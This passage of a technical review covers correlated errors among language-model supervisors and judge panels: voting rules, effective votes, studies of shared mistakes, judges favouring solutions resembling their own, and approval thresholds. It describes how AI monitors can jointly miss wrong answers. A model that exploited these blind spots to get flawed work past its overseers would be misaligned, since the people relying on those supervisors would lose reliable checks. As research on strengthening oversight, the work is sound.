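On MMLU, a set of questions from 57 subjects, six models chosen by the information method had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models. Using all 13 models raised the error rate to about 17.1%. Thirteen yes-or-no votes have 8,192 possible patterns, and the best label for each had to be estimated from only 8,000 labelled questions. Many patterns therefore appeared rarely or never. With exact probabilities, the extra votes could not have raised the error rate, but here the errors in estimating the rule outweighed the information the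 extra models added.

### What to measure before adding a supervisor

A developer needs labelled questions like those the panel will judge, and should measure:

- **The newcomer's error rates**, separately for right and wrong answers.
- **The labels it would change** under the intended voting rule, counting corrections and spoiled labels. Over 1,000 questions, adding two independent 70% supervisors to an 80% one would correct about 98 labels and spoil about 72. The net gain of 26 has a standard error of about 13, so even 1,000 questions may not settle the matter.
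- **Its mean squared error and its cross-moment with the panel's error**, if the panel averages scores.
- **The enlarged panel's accuracy on fresh questions**, if the developer used labels to choose its members or estimate their weights.

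## How often language models make the same mistakes, and why

To choose supervisors whose errors differ, a developer needs to know how often models err together. Some studies count how often two models choose the same wrong option, while others correlate the two models' errors across questions, so their figures are not interchangeable. Hard questions and faulty answer keys can raise either figure.

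### Choosing the same wrong option

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

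If models chose among the wrong options at random, they would agree on 33% of these questions on HELM and 12.7% on the Hugging Face leaderboard. The actual averages were 60% and 42.3%. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance.

This measure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it does not show how correlated their errors are. With only two labels, it would always be 100%, because each question has only one wrong label. It matters most for plurality votes, which do best when wrong votes are spread across different labels. At 60% agreement, wrong votes are spread much less than they would be if the models picked wrong labels at random.

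A tempting wrong option can produce the HELM figure without any link between the models. Suppose each model picks the most popular wrong option in 75% of its errors and each of the other two in 12.5%. Two models that do this independently will agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both get wrong. The option may be tempting because the models learned from the same text or because the question's writer designed it to catch a common mistake, and a plurality vote loses the same amount of accuracy in either case.

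Models give the same wrong answer less often when they aren't choosing from a list of options. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications, which state exactly what a program must do. When two specifications for the same task were both wrong, they had the same meaning in 25.2% of pairs on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. Both specifications in each pair came from the same model setting, which might be expected to increase the overlap. Writing the two specifications in different formal languages lowered the figures to 21.9% and 5.7%.

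### A similarity measure that corrects for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer when each samples from its own probabilities for the options. The expected agreement is the chance that two independent models would agree if they gave the correct option the same average probabilities as the real models do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options.

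Supervisors A and B from the first section agree on 72 of 100 two-way questions, and would agree on 58 if they were independent. If they give only their answers, without probabilities, κ is (0.72 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 1/3, the same as their error correlation. The two measures are equal whenever two supervisors are equally accurate and there are two labels. If the questions instead have four options, and A and B choose the same wrong one on only eight of the 16 questions they both get wrong, observed agreement is 64%, expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52%, and κ falls to 0.25. The error correlation is still 1/3, because it doesn't depend on which wrong option each supervisor chose.

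Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers, so that models derived from one another would not inflate the result. More accurate models were more similar in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro (a set of difficult multiple-choice questions) and on most of the 23 reasoning tasks in a second collection.

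Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can give two identical models a κ of zero. Suppose both models give the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong options 0.1 on every question. Observed and expected agreement are then both 52%. Models that become more confident can therefore look more similar without sharing more mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rises with accuracy when they used only each model's top answer, so that finding does not depend on this effect.

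### Error correlations among more recent models

Most of the models in these two studies are now old. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models in June 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as cheaper ones. The mean error correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of mostly easy questions and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. By the effective-votes formula, a panel with these correlations could have at most 2.2 effective votes on the mixture and 2.6 on MMLU-Pro, however many models it included.

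Chen also found that all 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The statistical model with one normally distributed shared factor predicted only 2.1% when fitted to the same answers, with a latent correlation of 0.78. All the models therefore fail together more often than the pairwise figures imply. However, the excess is only about ten problems, and a mistake in the answer key or in reading the models' answers could also make all 67 look wrong. In the 15-model experiment, Chen had to regrade the answers because the first grading program had misjudged the accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick by 26 points.

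Multiple-choice questions can hide gaps in knowledge that models share. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so 67 guessing models would almost never all be wrong. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without the options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. A panel of five language models graded these answers, so some of the shared failures may be grading errors.

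Much higher correlations can come from a mismatch between the question and the scoring. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) compared predictions of regression coefficients from Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. The models' errors on 34 coefficients had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, partly because their predictions resembled the overall association between two variables, while the scoring used the association with other variables held constant. Allowing for this difference lowered the correlations on real data, but not in a test with randomized data.

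### Forecasts and rough estimates

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, all with outcomes that were already known. A forecast's error was the probability minus the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77.

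The models might have seen some outcomes in their training data, so as a check, Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three had been right and nearly certain. The average correlation on the remaining 414 was 0.78.

Unpredictable events raise this correlation no matter how different the forecasters are. Suppose the events are fair coin flips, and two forecasters give probabilities that vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome, with a variance of 0.25, is part of both errors, and each forecast adds its own variance of 0.04. The errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, which is higher than the models' 0.77 even though the forecasts are independent. So the models' 0.77 can't be compared with error correlations on questions that have a knowable answer.

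Spiro contrasts this correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 that an earlier study reported for human forecasters, but a fair comparison would use the same events. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared failing. The site's human forecasts also had only about half the mean squared error of the best model's, so people who could follow the news avoided much of the models' error.

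When language models estimate quantities, much of their error depends on the question and is shared across models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates, and measured errors in powers of ten. Across questions, the errors of two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.91 if the answers came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. With the question held fixed, one model's answers varied independently of each other.

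All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million. After correcting for this trend, the models' average errors on each question were still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Most of their shared error is therefore more specific than a general tendency to guess near the middle.

### Shared errors inside the models

Two models might give the same wrong answer while representing the question differently internally. If so, a developer could get more independent votes from the models' internal states than from their answers. In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open-weight models from five families and five sets of true and false claims.

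They read each model in two ways. One reading was the probability that the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The other came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims to tell true from false using the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each pair of models they measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both accept. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, with error correlation ρ, false agreement is

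p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

Because the formula covers only false claims, ρ excludes any correlation that arises because models do worse on false claims than on true ones.

Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% when both readings accepted equally many claims. Almost all of the improvement came from the first term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% because the probes were more accurate. The second term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%, and the average correlation was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for answers. Reading the internal states therefore made the votes more accurate but not more independent. The experiment turned off reasoning in the six models that could reason before answering, so the result may not hold for models that reason first.

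Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. A model that accepts both that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which this happens is a lower limit on the rate of false agreement. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are consistent. Once the models' general tendency to answer "yes" was removed, the check caught between 30% and 78% of their false agreements, depending on the data.

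### Difficulty and faulty answer keys

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model from educational testing. The statistical model gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty. It assumes that answers are independent given those abilities and difficulties, so any remaining correlation counts as excess. When the statistical model left out question difficulty, the excess correlations were mostly strong and positive, as in the earlier studies. Including difficulty shrank them sharply and made some slightly negative.

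This result depends on which models take part, because the researchers have to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. The excess correlation among OpenAI's models almost disappeared when Jo and colleagues analysed those models alone, and emerged when they added models from other companies. If all the models in a study share a weakness, the analysis will classify the questions it affects as hard. The researchers also gave each option a separate difficulty, so their correction also removes agreement on tempting wrong options.

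*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports one of the lowest figures, a mean correlation of −0.04 between the errors of 24 models (276 pairs) after a similar correction for ability and difficulty. But because difficulty was fitted to the same 24 models, their remaining errors on each question roughly cancel out. If they cancelled exactly and had the same variance for every model, the mean correlation would be −1/23, or −0.043, whatever the models had in common. The individual pairs are more informative, and the clearest excess correlation was between models within the Phi and Llama families.

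When models make the same mistakes because the items are hard, the panel suffers as much as it would from any other common cause. The figure corrected for difficulty helps explain why errors correlate, but a low figure doesn't mean the panel's votes will be independent.

Errors in the answer key are different, because a panel that "errs" on such a question is actually right. Suppose two supervisors judge two-way questions independently, and the key is wrong on 5% of them. Their errors, as measured against the key, will have these correlations:

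| True accuracy of both supervisors | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured error correlation** | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

As supervisors become more accurate, mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent errors. On an easy benchmark, this alone could make the best models seem to converge on the same mistakes. The effect is much smaller for models that make many real mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited the answer key for their estimation questions and found possible errors in 5.5% of the items, but removing those items changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%.

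### Open-ended answers and monoculture

Models also give similar responses to requests that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the responses using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

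Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the original study used too weak a baseline because it compared these similarities with those between responses to unrelated requests. Two responses to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs had similarities above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some homogeneity remains, but nobody can tell whether that amount is unusual without human responses to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues did confirm the finding about the favourite metaphor, as 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 newer models compared time to a river. They also found that changes to the prompt reliably made responses more varied.

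Models that write similarly do not necessarily make similar errors of judgment. Jiang and colleagues also tested language models as judges, which is closer to supervision, and found that they matched human ratings less well on responses where people's preferences differed. If all the judges on a panel shared one taste, they would give such a response a clear label even though people disagree about it.

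Researchers who study algorithmic monoculture examine what happens when many institutions rely on the same algorithm. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and all the models could have recognised this. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes such exclusion more likely. The dispute matters less for a panel of supervisors, because only shared errors harm its labels.

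### Where the shared errors come from

**Overlapping pretraining text** is the most obvious explanation for shared mistakes, since developers all draw on the public internet. None of these studies trained language models on different text while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence is indirect. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172, plausibly because they learned from common sources. If the models had equal error rates and made errors independently, each would have to be wrong on about 49% of the questions to produce that many unanimous errors.

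Spiro found that people's forecasts from before ChatGPT's release were too high or too low on much the same topics as the models' forecasts (correlation 0.87). This is consistent with the models having learned the bias from human writing, but the correlation is based on only five topics. Models could also share a bias without learning it from the same text. An estimator that knows little about a quantity will usually be more accurate if it guesses near the middle of the plausible range, so models could independently come to underestimate large quantities.

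Gorbett and colleagues varied the training data only for their probes. When they trained the two logistic probes in a pair on separate halves of the labelled claims, the error correlation fell by 0.043, but it did not fall for their other type of probe. Most of the correlation therefore came from the models or the claims.

**Training on other models' outputs** could pass on mistakes directly. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason that models give similar responses, but developers disclose too little about their training to test it. Kim and colleagues found that on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. One might have learned from the other's outputs, or they might have something else in common. Goel and colleagues left pairs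 from the same developer out of their comparison, but a model can also learn from a competitor's outputs.

**Similar post-training** is a somewhat better-supported explanation, because researchers can compare a model before and after it. Goel and colleagues compared a Falcon model with Llama and Mistral models of similar size and accuracy. The similarities were 0.04 and 0.02 before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and 0.17 and 0.16 after it. Similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among tuned models. The developers may have tuned their models on similar examples. But tuning can also change how confident a model is, which affects CAPA even if the model's mistakes stay the same.

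**Shared architecture** seems to matter less for language models. Goel and colleagues tested a Falcon model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. Before tuning, its similarity to the Falcon transformer was 0.06, higher than the Falcon transformer's similarity to Llama or Mistral, which are also transformers. After tuning, the similarity between the two Falcon models was 0.11, lower than the Falcon transformer's similarity to Llama or Mistral. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to agreement on errors, but such models may also share pretrained weights or a tuning recipe.

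Jo and colleagues ran a more controlled test with simpler predictors. They trained 57 models on the same half of a data set to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When the comparison included other types of model, the random forests' errors were more correlated than difficulty alone explained. The type of model can therefore affect how correlated errors are even when the training data are the same, at least for predictors this different from one another.

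A developer can't usually choose these factors separately, but can choose supervisors from different companies. The table compares error correlations within and between model families:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| **Chen, mixed questions** | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| **Chen, MMLU-Pro** | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| **Gorbett and colleagues, simpler probes** | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| **Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes** | 0.42 | 0.35 |

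Combining supervisors from different model families lowers the correlation between their errors, but most of it remains. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear family effect. A lower correlation only modestly reduces false agreement, where both supervisors accept a false claim. If two supervisors each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 17.5% at the original correlation has about the same effect. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them with one type of probe, and 8.4% within and 8.9% between with the other.

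**Convergence as accuracy rises** may be a separate cause or a result of the others. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate pairs of models agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for company and, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, for architecture and size. Question difficulty is an unlikely explanation for this trend. The hypothesis is that better models lose their individual mistakes first and keep those that come from misleading questions. Goel and colleagues tested the role of difficulty by sorting questions by how many models got them right, and found that similarity was about the same at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. Jo and colleagues' results show, however, that difficulty can account for much of the overall level of similarity.

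Models can be highly accurate without making the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work showing that, on many tasks, equally accurate models can give different answers in individual cases. It adds that standard training often fails to produce such variety unless developers aim for it.

### Judges that favour similar models

Jury theorems treat a voter's competence as a property of the voter and perhaps of the question. They implicitly assume that a supervisor's errors are unrelated to who produced the answer. This assumption can fail in supervision, because a supervisor that would have made the same mistake as the solver is likely to accept it.

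Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges saw no reference answers and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect" without reasoning first. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5 7B.

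The preference extended beyond siblings, as every judge tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to its own. Because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was weakest for the largest judges. The experiment did not change a model's similarity while holding its ability fixed, so it can't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, although shared errors would produce this pattern.

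The effect can be large even when the labels are about equally accurate for every solver. Suppose a supervisor solves each problem itself, is right on 70 of 100, and accepts any solution that matches its own. Solvers X and Y are each right on 60. X tends to make the supervisor's mistakes, while Y errs independently of it:

| Out of 100 solutions | Solver X | Solver Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Solver and supervisor both right** | 55 | 42 |
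| **Both wrong with the same answer** | 15 | 4 |
| **Accepted in total** | 70 | 46 |
| **Labelled correctly** | 80 | 78 |

The supervisor's labels make X look far better than Y, though the two are equally good. The supervisor accepts 15 of X's 40 wrong solutions but only four of Y's. It also rejects many more of Y's right solutions than X's, which offsets its fewer mistakes on Y's wrong ones, so its label accuracy of about 80% doesn't reveal the bias.

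Kim and colleagues found the same kind of distortion on HELM when they used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most for models from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct labels to calibrate error rates separately for each pair of judge and model.

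The conditional jury theorem can account for this by treating the solution being judged as one of the facts held fixed. The share of misleading questions then depends on which model's solutions the panel judges. If a developer measures a panel's accuracy or estimates its members' weights on one model's answers, the results may not hold for another model's. Adding supervisors helps only if they don't share the solver's mistakes, and they may share them even if the panel excludes the solver's own model family.

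## Panels of language-model judges tested against the theory

Testing the theory requires measuring both the correlation between judges' errors and the accuracy of their majority vote on the same panel, because the correlation does not determine the accuracy. Kohli did this with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B.

### Nine judges and 100 annotators

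The main task used 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI data set. The judges labelled each pair as entailment, contradiction or neither, and the most common label among 100 annotators served as the correct answer.

The judges were right on 64.4% to 71.8% of the questions, with an average of 67.5%. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which gives the panel 2.18 effective votes. The panel's vote was right on 72.0%, which is 4.5 points better than the average judge but only 0.2 better than the best, Qwen3-32B. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent votes, the panel was right on about 94%.

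All nine judges were right on 290 questions and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with these accuracies would all be right on about 29 questions in 1,000, and would almost never all be wrong. A wide margin was also much weaker evidence than it would have been with independent votes:

| Split among the nine judges | Questions | Majority label right | With independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
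| **9–0** | 319 | 90.9% | nearly 100% |
| **8–1** | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| **7–2** | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| **6–3** | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| **5–4** | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

On the other 111 questions, the judges' votes covered all three labels. Unanimous verdicts were the most reliable, so this panel shows no sign of the paradox of unanimity. The panel was right 72% of the time overall and 91% of the time when unanimous. Both figures fall between those for a panel of nine facing mixture A (80% and 71%) and one facing mixture B (63% and 99%).

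Kohli repeated the measurements on three more data sets. SNLI is another set of sentence pairs. In AlphaNLI, judges choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two responses.

| | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNLI** | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| **SNLI** | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
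| **AlphaNLI** | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| **RewardBench** | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was less accurate than its best judge on all three. RewardBench had the fewest effective votes, but the panel's accuracy there also came closest to what independent votes would have achieved, because the individual judges made few errors for voting to correct.

### What the shortfall measures

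Kohli attributes the shortfall to mistakes that the models share, and estimates that difficulty explains only 6.8% of it on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten difficulty groups instead of three. But the groups are based on human disagreement, which is a poor guide to what is hard for models, since its rank correlation with disagreement among the nine judges was only 0.30. A question that is easy for people but hard for models ends up in the easy group, where, in the simulation, the other judges usually outvote a mistaken one.

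The 94% benchmark therefore depends on what the simulation holds fixed. The judges answered at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. If the simulation held each question fixed, every vote would be almost certain in advance, and "independent" votes would give the panel's actual accuracy of 72%. The 22-point shortfall would vanish, though the panel would be no more accurate. The shortfall measures the accuracy lost to everything the judges share beyond what human disagreement captures, and a developer shouldn't expect a better choice of models to recover all of it.

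The answer key is another weakness. Of the 51 questions that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of questions with the most human disagreement, and on 22 no label had the support of half the annotators. On average, 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, which implies a mean correlation of about 0.30. The judges also all tended to choose "contradiction" too readily, which accounted for about half of the 51 failures although only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions.

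On RewardBench, which has a more reliable answer key, the correlation between the judges' errors was 0.44. But with judges this accurate, a few mistakes in the key could account for much of that correlation, as in the earlier calculation for faulty answer keys.

Kohli also estimates that panels of people have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence tasks, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favours people. Kohli drew ten labels per question from the pooled human labels, treating annotators as interchangeable, and used the majority label of the same annotators as the answer key. On a question with two options, at least half the annotators therefore agree with the key by construction. If most annotators misread a sentence, they are still scored as right, and models that read it correctly are scored as wrong.

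One judge can match or beat a panel of nine, but this helps a developer only if they can identify that judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but it was right on 68.3% of MNLI questions, 3.7 points below the panel. A developer who chose it for its SNLI results would have gotten more accurate labels on MNLI from the panel's vote.

### Judging answers known to be right or wrong

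Li and Hai avoided the ambiguous answer key by giving 28 models items whose correctness was already known. The models checked 400 factual claims against evidence, 400 solutions to arithmetic problems (half with a planted error), 357 short programs (157 with a change that made them fail a test) and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They replied "approve" or "reject" without reasoning first. Twenty were open-weight models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, and eight were hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model judged every item once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7, producing 174,384 votes in total.

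Between open-weight models from different families, the average latent correlation was 0.58 on right answers and 0.60 on wrong ones. At 80% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between votes. That is close to Kohli's 0.39, so correlations of this size can arise without ambiguous labels.

### Attempts to make judges differ

**Changing the prompt** had almost no effect on Kohli's panel, and neither did raising the temperature:

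| MNLI, nine judges | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original prompt, temperature 0** | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| **Reworded prompt** | 0.394 | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| **Labels in reverse order** | 0.399 | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| **Temperature 0.5** | 0.393 | 2.17 | 71.8% |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 0.456 | 1.94 | 69.2% |

In each test, all nine judges received the same new prompt. The correlation therefore doesn't depend on one wording, but the table doesn't show whether giving each judge a different prompt would help. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this by reordering the options for one judge at a time in their panel of 32. The judge's labels changed, but in 86 of 91 comparisons they stayed more closely related to the other judges' labels than if they had changed equally often but independently. In 37 comparisons, the reordering made the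 judge more like the rest of the panel.

Prompts that give a model different information can do better. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each speaker in recordings of city council meetings as an official or a member of the public. One version was given labelled examples from a fixed pool, another was given other speakers from around the same time in the meeting, and a third was given the speakers immediately before and after. On 1,761 speakers, the three versions were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The vote's lead over the best version could be due to chance (p = 0.097), but its leads over the other two are unlikely to be. If the three versions' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time, so it achieved about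 a quarter of the gain over the average version that independence would have given.

**Resampling one model** adds very little. In Li and Hai's data, repeated votes from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three samples reduced the panel's loss (a weighted total of its errors) by only 0.001.

Step-by-step reasoning had opposite effects in the two studies. It raised the error correlation in Kohli's panel. Among eleven of Li and Hai's open-weight models, it lowered the latent correlation on wrong answers in all four tasks, by 0.13 to 0.36, although the decrease on arithmetic could be due to chance. The eight hosted models showed no clear change, but too few pairs could be measured to detect a moderate one. The tasks may explain the difference between the studies. Reasoning helps a judge find a planted error, but on an ambiguous sentence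 it may lead every judge to the same strict reading, which most annotators didn't share. The accuracy of Kohli's panel also fell, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Mixing model families made little difference. In Kohli's study, pairs of judges from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for groups of seven. Li and Hai found no reliable family effect after adjusting for how capable the models were.

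Adding more judges did not help either. Li and colleagues' 32 judges had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, each fewer than Kohli's nine judges had. The effective-votes formula gives a mean correlation between judges of about 0.49 on MNLI.

### Predicting how a panel will do

Li and Hai tested whether measured correlations predict a panel's errors on new questions. They define a panel's loss as

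share of right answers rejected + κ × share of wrong answers accepted.

The weight κ is the harm of accepting a wrong answer divided by the harm of rejecting a right one, multiplied by the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. If half of all answers are wrong and accepting a wrong one does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, κ is 4.

They estimated the models' acceptance rates and correlations on half of the items. They then predicted the losses of panels of three to nine models on the other half, for values of κ from 0.25 to 4 and every possible number of required approvals. The predictions explained 96.7% of the variation in the actual losses with a separate correlation for each pair of models, 90.6% with one average correlation, and 84.0% with independence assumed.

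Even the independence model does well here because much of the variation comes from differences between tasks and between values of κ. Within a single task and value of κ, the best model explained between 66% and 98% of the variation, with a median of 94%. In 77% of cases, the pairwise correlations estimated for a panel were mutually inconsistent and had to be adjusted. The new items came from the same four data sets, so the test doesn't show that the correlations would carry over to another task.

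Larger panels did better where the models were competent. When Li and Hai enlarged random panels from three models to 25, the average loss fell from 0.245 to 0.194 on factual claims and also fell on programs and misconceptions, but it rose from 0.895 to 0.921 on arithmetic solutions. Many of the small models could barely distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, and the jury theorems do not guarantee a gain from adding such voters.

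*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tests a simpler model of panels in which language models each solve a problem and then vote on the answer. The model assumes that the chance of being right varies between questions according to a beta distribution, the same family of distributions that Berg's urn produces. Its inputs are the language models' average accuracy, their error correlation and how often their wrong answers coincide. Across seven benchmarks, its predictions of the vote's accuracy were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The largest error was on 30 competition problems, where it predicted 53.1% and the panel got 43.3%. The inputs came from the same questions as the results, so this is a weaker test than Li and Hai's.

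### How many approvals to require

A panel can require any number of approvals to accept an answer, not just a majority. The best number depends on how the judges err and on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one.

Suppose five supervisors each accept 80% of correct solutions and 25% of wrong ones, and κ is 4. In the first case, they err independently. In the second, 10% of the wrong solutions contain a convincing mistake. Each supervisor accepts 90% of those and about 18% of the other wrong solutions, so it still accepts 25% of wrong solutions overall.

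| Approvals required | Right solutions rejected | Wrong ones accepted, independent | Loss | Wrong ones accepted, convincing mistakes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 of 5** | 5.8% | 10.4% | 0.47 | 13.7% | 0.61 |
| **4 of 5** | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.33 | 9.6% | 0.65 |
| **5 of 5** | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.68 | 5.9% | 0.91 |

The panel should require four approvals if errors are independent, but only three if there are convincing mistakes. A wrong solution that fools three supervisors will then often fool a fourth, so requiring a fourth approval catches fewer wrong solutions while still rejecting just as many right ones. Dependence can also raise the best threshold. If κ were 20, it would rise from four with independent errors to five with convincing mistakes.

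Li and Hai prove that raising κ never lowers the best threshold, whatever the dependence between votes. They also show that if errors correlate more strongly on wrong answers than on right ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than near-unanimous approval, as in the paradox of unanimity. In their data, the average correlation was almost the same on wrong answers as on right ones, though the two differed for some pairs of models.

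They then measured how much a well-chosen threshold is worth. Averaged over tasks, types of panel and five values of κ, and multiplied by 100, the losses on new items were:

| Rule | Loss |
|---|---|
| **Majority** | 60.25 |
| **Best threshold if votes were independent** | 52.50 |
| **Best threshold given the measured correlations** | 50.77 |

Choosing a threshold from the models' acceptance rates and the weights given to the two kinds of error produced 82% of the total improvement, and modelling the dependence produced the rest. The gain from modelling the dependence was 1.73, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 2.33, so it is probably real but small. The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, and many of those differences must have mattered little. A developer for whom the two kinds of error are about equally bad might gain less, since four of the five values of κ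 gave one kind more weight.

The benefit also depended on having different models on the panel. Choosing the threshold with measured correlations reduced the loss by 19.9% for panels that included several models, but by only 2.0% for panels of samples from one model.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) describes a strict version of such a rule, in which a committee of judges accepts database code only if every judge approves. With the council-meeting classifiers, a stricter rule made the labels more accurate but found fewer of the public speakers. When two classifiers had to agree before labelling someone a member of the public, up to 93.0% of those labels were right, but the pair that reached 93.0% found only 65.2% of the public speakers. The most permissive rule, which needed only one of two classifiers to apply the label, found 85.4% of them, and 80.3% of its labels were right.

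### Changing the weights or the members

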